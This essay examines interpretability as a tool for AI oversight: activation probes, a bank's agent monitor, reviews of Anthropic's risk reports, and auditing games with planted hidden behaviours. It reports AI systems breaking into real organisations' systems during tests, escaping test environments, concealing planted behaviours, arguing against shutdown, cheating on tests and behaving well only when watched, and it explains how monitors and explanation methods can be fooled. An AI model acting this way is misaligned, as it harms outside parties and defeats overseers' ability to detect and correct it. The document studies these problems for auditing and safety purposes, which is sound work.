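Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws, a skill that ordinary capability tests can measure. Neither card describes Anthropic stopping a release because of something in a model's activations, although researchers may have used activations to find and fix problems earlier in training.

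### When the reader is a program

A researcher can study only a few of a model's answers this closely. To cover the rest, a company needs a program to read the activations, usually a probe. A simple probe calculates:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. If *h* contains 5,000 numbers, each check takes about 5,000 multiplications. The model does billions for each word and computes the activations anyway, so a company could run a probe on every request with little extra computation.

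Rare problems are still hard to catch. Suppose a company gets 100 million requests a day, and one in 100,000 seeks help with a serious attack. A probe that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others would raise about 900 true alarms and 100,000 false ones a day. The company could send the flagged requests to a slower, more accurate check, or raise the threshold and miss more attacks. An outsider who doesn't know the threshold can't tell how many attacks the probe misses.

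A probe's score becomes an explanation only when a person uses it to find out why the model behaved as it did. When a probe blocks a request automatically, nobody uses the score that way. Interpretability can therefore become common inside a company without anyone reading more explanations.

Anthropic put interpretability to practical use for Mythos Preview by monitoring activations at large scale on transcripts from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model gets rewards for good results. Monitoring customers' requests as they arrive is harder, because a probe has to keep up with the traffic and handle inputs unlike those it was trained on.

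Lindsey thinks improving and deploying such monitoring is increasingly urgent because models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems this way than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A company that relies on written reasoning will miss more as this continues, and training that penalises what a model writes could make the problem worse.

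### A prototype from Barclays

Banks are also interested in reading activations. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), both of Barclays, propose a monitor for AI agents that use tools, such as a market-data service or a system for placing trades. The monitor reads the model's activations just before each action, because an ordinary log shows a bad trade only after the agent has placed it.

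Their program averages the activations over the last 32 tokens (short pieces of text) at several layers, and a sparse autoencoder splits the result into features. One probe uses these features to predict whether the next step needs a tool, and another predicts whether the tool action would be low, medium or high risk. A bank could then allow the action, send it to someone for review, or block it.

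In one recorded conversation about finance, the user asked for Tesla's income statement, and the first probe estimated a 0.881 probability that the agent needed a tool. The estimate fell to 0.202 at the follow-up turn, which needed no new data.

Tatsat and Shater tested the probes on two open models, using recorded tasks they had kept out of training. The table's rows for guessing follow from their counts.

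| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a tool is needed: probe's accuracy | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy from always guessing "yes" | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Level of risk: probe's accuracy | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy from always guessing "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk actions the probe identified | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |

The first probe clearly detects something. The second probe's 90.3% is less impressive than it looks, because most actions were low risk and a monitor that rated every action low risk would score almost as well. The probe identified most of the high-risk actions, which that monitor would miss. But for GPT-OSS, it rated 17 of the 69 high-risk actions as low risk, and a bank that relied on it would have let those through.

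The monitor looks most useful for catching steps that an agent skips. In a replay of recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to use a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures. But in the accuracy test, it also wrongly reported that a tool was needed in 225 of 966 steps. If half of all steps need a tool and these error rates hold, about 45% of its warnings of a skipped tool would be false. That could be acceptable before a large trade, but staff would soon tire of the warnings if they interrupted every lookup.

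On the same recorded tasks, probes that read the activations directly were more accurate than probes that used the autoencoder's features. Tatsat and Shater prefer the features because a person can inspect them, and they rate the resulting probes as more useful for audits. Some of the features support this. For Gemma, the features that most strongly indicated high risk had labels such as "usernames, passwords, authentication". For GPT-OSS, though, they included "motivation / overcoming challenges", which would not help an auditor understand why the monitor had stopped a payment.

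Even the sensible labels may be less informative than they look. Tatsat and Shater used groups of keywords to decide which actions, such as logging in, counted as high risk. A probe that responds to mentions of passwords may therefore have learned little more than the keyword rule that produced its training labels.

They also tested whether the probe depended on the features they had picked out. Removing the top ten features reversed four of ten predictions for GPT-OSS, but removing 200 reversed only one of ten for Gemma. They note that this shows what the probe relies on, and that they would need a different experiment to show that the features cause the agent's actions. They had not deployed the monitor, and no auditor or bank employee took part in the tests.

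### Quality control or oversight?

Oversight of an AI system means someone examines it with enough independence, access and authority to have it changed or stopped. An engineer who uses an attribution graph to repair her own model is doing quality control. It is harder to classify the work of safety staff who didn't build the model but work for the company that did.

Critics can argue that none of this is oversight, because the company decides what its staff examine, how long they have and what it publishes. Defenders can reply that someone has to examine the model first, and only the company's staff have the weights, the training data and enough experience with the tools.

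Company staff have far more access to a model than outside evaluators do. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it got ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR was assessing how well the model could do AI research, and may not have needed the model's activations for that. But to check a suspicion about the model's motives, it would have had to rely on the model's written reasoning.

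Staff can also act earlier than outside evaluators. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting employees use Mythos Preview widely, because it feared the model might damage the company's own systems. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the system card came out. An evaluator who arrives shortly before public release is too late to prevent such damage.

The evidence on independence is more mixed. Anthropic publishes unflattering findings. In the Mythos Preview card, it warns that its methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic behaviour in much more advanced systems. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by two named employees and the other by METR.

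Yet some important judgements have rested on employees' opinions. Anthropic has a stricter safety level for models that can automate AI research, which it could easily have ruled out for Opus 4.6 if the model had scored below certain thresholds. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those thresholds, but the company still ruled out the stricter level, relying mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 staff. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, though some thought it could with good enough supporting software. The staff may well have been right, since they knew the work and the model better than anyone else, but they also worked for a company that wanted to release the model.

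Staff with complete access can still miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR.

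Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. The company already had the missing transcripts, but its staff noticed the gap only when they had to prepare material for someone else.

In another case, an outside body, the UK AI Security Institute, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported this in August 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined what the behaviour revealed about the model's alignment, and the institute published its own investigation alongside it.

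Lindsey cites both investigations as examples of a growing need for interpretability, because such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Activations are a natural place to look for that, but behavioural tests can also answer some of these questions. The institute replayed its exercise and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks didn't fall, so a mistaken belief that the target was fictional can't fully explain the attacks.

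The case for calling in-house work oversight is weakest on authority. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams tested the model's dangerous abilities and wrote a report, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the report. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then decided which safety level applied. The reviewers could object, but the company does not say they could block a release.

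The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview comes closer to oversight, because wide internal use had to wait for it. But the company itself chose to hold the review and set its length, and it later reported problems in its safety processes that it found after using the model internally.

An employee can still serve as a reviewer. Banks employ their own model validators, and American regulators want them to have enough standing to get a model changed. But regulators can also inspect the validators' work and act if it is poor. In-house interpretability could serve as a first layer of oversight in the same way, provided someone outside the company could examine the results and insist on a response.

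### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work in the autumn of 2026 shows how far an outsider can currently do that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, explains why the company thought its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", or skill at doing harm undetected, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others concern monitoring and other safeguards at the company.

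Interpretability is most directly relevant to whether misalignment has gone unnoticed. Anthropic gives four arguments that it hasn't, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. The report also includes a review by Claude, which is not an independent judge of the risk from Claude models.

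Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well.

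They were much more critical of the evidence about the models' aims, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that the company left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their doubt about detection matters a great deal. Let *q* be the probability that a model is misaligned before anyone tests it, and *m* the probability that the tests would miss it. If an aligned model always passes, then:

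probability that a model is misaligned, given that it passed = *qm* / (*qm* + 1 − *q*)

Suppose *q* is 10%. A pass reduces the probability of misalignment to about 1.1% if the tests miss one misaligned model in ten, but only to about 8.2% if they miss eight in ten. Running more tests won't help much if a model can recognise all of them. Interpretability could reduce *m* by exposing a model that behaves well only when tested, but an outsider has to know how often the method itself fails before giving its results much weight.

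METR's agreement rested on the models' limited abilities, so any interpretability evidence Anthropic supplied can't have been the main basis for it. That reassurance won't last if models keep improving. Once a model can cause a catastrophe, the case for releasing it has to depend on its aims and on the safeguards around it, and METR found those parts of the case less convincing.

Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the argument was convincing, but not whether the company had left out contrary evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

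METR got much more access for its next assessment, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's wider findings on AI research at Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

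| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's interpretability researchers | Employees | Weights and activations | Can report problems and recommend changes |
| Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team | Employees, separate from the teams whose work they review | The capability report | Can criticise it before senior staff decide |
| METR, October 2026 | Outside organisation, but Anthropic could veto the review | The internal risk report | Can disagree in public, unless vetoed |
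| METR, November 2026 | Outside organisation, but Anthropic could redact non-public information | The private risk report and extensive other data | Can disagree in public |

None of these reviewers clearly meets all three conditions. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

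The ties are a fair reason for caution, though the reviews METR published after Gyges wrote were hardly deferential. The objection about authority is stronger, because Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September 2026 to giving embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In the passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess models and training. They might be able to request an investigation of a model's activations that the company had not planned, and to see the results before anyone edited them. Bank supervisors can call on a regulator with legal powers, but the passage gives the evaluators no power to delay a release.

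## Do interpretability tools help auditors find hidden behaviour?

Outside evaluators want access to models' activations, but this is useful only if it helps them find problems. Nobody can tell from a real audit whether it does, because an auditor who finds nothing wrong may have missed something. Researchers therefore use auditing games, in which they train a model to have a particular behaviour, give it to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often they find it. A tool's uplift is the success rate of investigators who have the tool minus that of investigators who don't.

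In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in which human teams had to investigate a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to make that model. The first step is to train it on invented documents about a fake Oxford paper, which lists 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Further training then teaches it to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it is doing so. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because the fake paper lists that as something reward models score highly.

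*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. With four teams and one model, it is hard to separate a tool's value from its users' skill, and nobody can repeat the exercise after learning the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier success at this game depended crucially on access to the training data. Searching documents may therefore have helped the successful teams more than reading activations did.

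### An AI investigator and 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the audit as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One copy subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations about AI safety, and another gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise.

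The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on chats that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents that described it, written as reports of tests on a fictional AI system. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. A weaker method showed them examples of not confessing, and a stronger one also showed them confessions to avoid. Combining the two ways of planting with the two ways of discouraging confession gave four versions of each behaviour, for a total of 56 models.

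The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and write its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. This standard is generous, since a real auditor who brought a developer ten suspicions and was wrong about nine would soon lose credibility. The investigator examined each model 16 times per configuration, for a total of 896 attempts in each.

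| Added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second model writes many pieces of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The target writes the user's messages in many different chats | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | A second model chooses the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
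| Any of these three without a helper | The investigator has to do the work itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Supplies transcripts from automated tests of the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction associated with honesty to the target's activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools: honesty steering, another kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model seems likely to output. The white-box tools' average effect depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model.

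| What the target learned from | Training against confession | Average effect of the white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Less than one percentage point |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 points |

The researchers had refined their tools on 12 models with the weaker training, which may have inflated the results for those models. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best, each beating ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little on any class of model.

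Interpretability tools helped much more in some cases than the averages suggest. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of that model, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, eight with a sparse autoencoder (whose features pointed it towards AI governance) and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded 15 times with text completion or prefilling, neither of which needs access to the model's internals.

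The 58.0% figure probably overstates how well the black-box tools work, too. Text completion found the behaviour more than 80% of the time in models that had learned from documents, perhaps because continuing raw text reproduced something like those documents. Models with real faults have seldom been trained on thousands of documents describing them. The hardest class was the models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. On these, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

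### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Some tools that produced good evidence in separate tests still didn't help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool leads to the right answer only if it reveals useful evidence and the investigator consults it and draws the right conclusion. Suppose a tool reveals useful evidence in 90% of audits. If the investigator consults the tool in a third of those and interprets the evidence correctly half the time, the tool would lead to the right answer in only 15% of audits.

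Much of the problem was that the agent under-used its tools. It never used text completion in two-thirds of the attempts where it had that tool without a helper. When it had prefilling, it often started the target's response with words the target would probably have produced anyway. The helper model made such a difference because it produced many varied inputs without the investigator having to think of them.

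Noisy tools also distracted the agent from better ideas. A model steered towards honesty often reports faults it doesn't have, and the agent then spent its time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the model had a self-preservation motive. Petri did help the agent find one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone. But the agent found a model's excessive concern for animals in only 37 of 64 attempts with Petri, down from 60 with chat alone.

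The agent could read the right evidence and still fail to recognise what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint of this behaviour, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding.

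Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a more capable investigator could close some of this gap. Auditors still have to judge a tool by how much it improves their own success, because a developer's demonstration that the tool can reveal a planted behaviour doesn't include the steps where Haiku went wrong.

### When asking the model is enough

An apparent benefit from these tools can also be misleading if the investigator could have got the same information by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a game to control for this. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules, each based on one to four of ten pieces of information. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might depend on how closely anyone was watching and whether the system kept logs.

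A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third got no training in explanation, and a third learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong information. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, usually along with the output of one tool, and then predicted the model's other decisions.

| What the agent saw | Truthful models | No explanation training | Misleading models |
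|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's own explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Also relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Also sparse-autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Also circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the models worked best when they explained themselves truthfully. Otherwise, the only white-box methods that reliably helped were those that used gradients. The best of these was relevance patching, a form of feature attribution related to the methods engineers were using in 2019. It did better than the newer tools for language models.

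Zhong and colleagues also found why most of the tools failed. A sparse autoencoder might show that the model was reading the field for logging, but the model read that field whether or not logging affected the decision. When the researchers used the tools' scores to separate the fields that affected the decision from those that didn't, the gradient methods scored above 0.79, while sparse autoencoders scored about 0.5, which is what guessing would score.

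They also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. For the best possible use of the evidence:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the earlier decisions and the model's explanation. If *I* is zero, the tool can't help. If *I* is 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits), the gain can't exceed five percentage points.

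### Reading a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a more encouraging result with a new tool, the natural-language autoencoder. One copy of a language model turns an activation *h* into a short text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training makes the rebuilt activation *ĥ* as close as possible to the original by minimising:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must contain much of the original's information, but some of its statements may still be false. The tool sometimes invents details, such as a phrase that never appeared in the conversation, so researchers look for themes that recur in several descriptions.

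In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI agent used the paper's tool to investigate a model that put chocolate in recipes. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models. Agents with the tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any of the training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the motive connecting them.

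The increase from under 3% to at least 12% is a real improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The researchers also trained the tool on a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias, an advantage that an auditor of a new model wouldn't have. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Agents that could search the model's early training documents often found the fake Oxford paper almost immediately, and the new tool didn't help them. An auditor who has to choose between the tool and the training data might do better to ask for the data.

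Another approach is to train a model to report what it has learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) does this with an add-on to the model and reports better results on AuditBench than any white-box or black-box tool. *WaXup* (2026) refines the training and raises the rate at which AuditBench models report their planted behaviour by 4.7 percentage points on average. These results are promising, but an auditor would still need to confirm the add-on's output by other means, because it is a model's account of itself.

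Sparse autoencoders have had successes too. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives in each of two models, including promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The highest-ranked features pointed directly to the dessert, and suppressing features completely stopped the planted behaviour. But the method found those features by comparing conversations that showed the behaviour with conversations that didn't, and an auditor who already had the first set could have learned about the dessert by reading it.

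### A mistake about random numbers

Auditors also need to explain behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in models' answers to real users' prompts. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 answers to each prompt, and an AI agent picks out something unexpected. The agent then edits the prompt, collects another 30 answers, and checks whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. After about ten of these experiments, it proposes a cause, and a separate judge checks whether the experiments support it. Each investigation costs about $2 in model fees.

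In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random number *r* that is at least 0 and less than 1, then returns:

⌊*r* × max⌋ + min

The brackets mean rounding down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part is a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma's output gave the range as 2 to 9, and the range was wrong in 26 of 30 answers.

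CHIVE's agent renamed max and min to a and b and changed nothing else in the code. The error then appeared in only one of 30 answers. It returned when the agent used the names "upper" and "lower", and largely disappeared with "multiplier" and "offset". These results, which the agent obtained without examining any activations, suggest that Gemma relied on the meaning of the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

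Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test interpretability tools. They gave an AI predictor the original conversation and a claim, for instance that renaming max and min to a and b would change how often the error occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The predictor estimated the probability that the claim was true. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers kept only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points, making the claim true, or by at most 15, making it false. The false claims were plausible because CHIVE's agent had picked those edits as worth trying.

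Some predictors could also consult one of three activation-reading tools up to five times. The table gives each predictor's score on 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor saw | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
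| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Also an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Also a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Also a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers allowed more consultations, rewrote the instructions, and left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to find better settings, but none of this helped. The result is more credible because the researchers had reason to hope the tools would work. All four had helped to develop activation oracles, and three had worked on natural-language autoencoders.

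The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the thing the edit would change, but seldom connected them. The researchers examined 479 true claims, meaning those where the edit did change the behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder's output made the causal link explicit for three of them (0.6%). Looser hints appeared for 47% of true claims but also for 30% of false ones, and they mostly repeated information the predictor already had in the conversation.

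Sometimes the output misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch but didn't name a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in its prompt. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

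Even a doubtful explanation can suggest hypotheses to test, but Karvonen and colleagues question whether auditors need interpretability tools to come up with them. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, described each behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for their best guesses at the cause. In one case, where Opus 4.6 misreported a calculator's result, both models named the published cause as their first guess in all ten attempts. Across the four cases, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Auditors may therefore need more help choosing between explanations than coming up with them.

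CHIVE left out several white-box methods. Its predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing the prompt would have revealed the answer and changing the activations would have nearly revealed it. This ruled out steering and activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another prompt. In a real audit, such interventions are among the main reasons to want white-box access. CHIVE also didn't test gradient methods, the ones that helped in Pando.

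The researchers also kept only behaviours that a change to the prompt could explain. Auditors can explain those without an interpretability tool, as the random-number case shows. Such a tool would be most valuable for questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised a test. Failure on the easier problem suggests, but doesn't prove, that the tools would also fail on the harder one. The investigators in these 2026 studies were all AI agents, and experienced researchers might get more out of the same tools, as the human teams apparently did in 2025.

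### Planted and natural behaviour

Activation oracles did badly in CHIVE but had done well on planted secrets. Anthropic used one to recover the secret word from a model trained to give hints about the word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. A planted secret shows up in the activations as a concept that doesn't appear in the conversation, so an investigator can look for concepts like that. The words "max" and "min" caused Gemma's mistake, but they were in the conversation and their presence wasn't suspicious.

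How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any discussion of the military. They used several training methods, adjusted so that the resulting models showed each quirk about equally often. An AI investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly and 16.3% of the time in models trained to imitate another model's answers. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's ordinary training, which is more like how a real fault might arise.

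Even these rates came from comparing a model's activations with those of its original version. The tools usually did worse without that comparison, and a frontier model may have no clean earlier version to compare it with. Szablewski and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters, far smaller than any frontier model, so the exact rates may not carry over.

Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested some of the Pando models and found that training had damaged their ability to chat and reason. When the researchers retrained 80 of the models more gently, the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities had recovered most. Some of the failures in Pando may therefore be due more to damaged models than to bad tools.

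Wang and colleagues then planted medical biases in a more capable model, such as a tendency to recommend low doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 versions. All three white-box tools they tried helped the agent find the racial bias. But for a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients, honesty steering lowered the agent's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Without white-box tools, the agent did best when the model mentioned the bias in its chain of thought, so the tools are most needed when it doesn't.

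### Models that conceal well

Black-box methods sometimes fail against models that hide their faults. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Jordan Taylor and others in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. But in AuditBench, the white-box tools also did worst on the models trained more strongly not to confess. Those models refuse to admit their behaviour but still show it in the right circumstances. None of the 14 behaviours involves acting well whenever the model recognises a test, so AuditBench can't show which tools would detect that.

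In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) come closer. They trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. For example, one left out obvious dangers, and another argued against being shut down. Ten kinds of prompting attack could not distinguish these models from well-behaved versions.

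Their solution was to train each model briefly on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while updating only a small, random share of its weights. A model that already has the behaviour should need less training to show it openly. They measure this with:

*R* = score after training a share *p* of the weights / score after training all of them

The score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. If *R* is close to 1 when *p* is small, the model probably had the behaviour already. All five models learned their own hidden behaviour faster than the well-behaved versions did.

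The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. An earlier search through many prompts had found that the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With *p* at 5%, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

An outsider could run this test without seeing the weights if the developer offered a suitable fine-tuning service, which would avoid some of the security risks of fuller access. But Kane and colleagues haven't compared the test with other tools in a realistic audit. It also shows only that a model has a behaviour, not why. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, but she has to suspect the behaviour already to write the training examples.

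## What should an explanation for an auditor contain?

An engineer who explains her own model wants the explanation to be right, because a wrong one wastes her time. An auditor may have to get the explanation from the company she is auditing. That company would usually prefer her to find nothing wrong, and it decides how much she can see. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a recent example. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

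*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls debugging a cooperative setting, because everyone wants the most informative explanation. A refused loan is an adversarial setting, because the bank expects the applicant to use its explanation against it and so has a reason to offer one that she can't contest. An auditor's position can fall between the two. A bank that deals with the same auditor for years has some reason to be truthful, but only if the auditor can detect a false explanation.

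### Making a biased model look innocent

LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial inputs, such as altered copies of an application. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to exploit this. A bank could build a model that decides real applications by race but applies an innocent rule whenever an input looks artificial. LIME and SHAP would then mostly describe the innocent rule. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to make such explanations harder to fool. An auditor could also compare the decisions on real applications, where the model has to discriminate for the bias to have any effect.

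Bordt and colleagues argue that a provider can shape explanations without a special attack, by choosing the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data and, to some extent, the model. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP explained them differently in a case where they agreed. On breast-cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels. These examples from small public datasets show how much choice a company has, but not how often companies exploit it.

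An explanation that makes a model look unbiased is good evidence only if a biased model would seldom have produced one like it. Suppose a biased model has a 10% chance of looking unbiased under any one combination of explanation method and settings. If the bank tries 20 combinations and the results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one makes the model look unbiased. Real methods have a lot in common, so the true figure would be lower, but the auditor can't estimate it unless she knows how many combinations the bank tried.

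The bank can also train many models and pick the one that suits it. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) examines what auditors can catch with different amounts of disclosure. An auditor with the training code and data can find out whether someone has edited a model's parameters by hand, but she probably can't tell whether the bank chose the model from many others. Retraining it from the same code and data would give the same result and show nothing about the models the bank rejected.

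### What one honest counterfactual reveals

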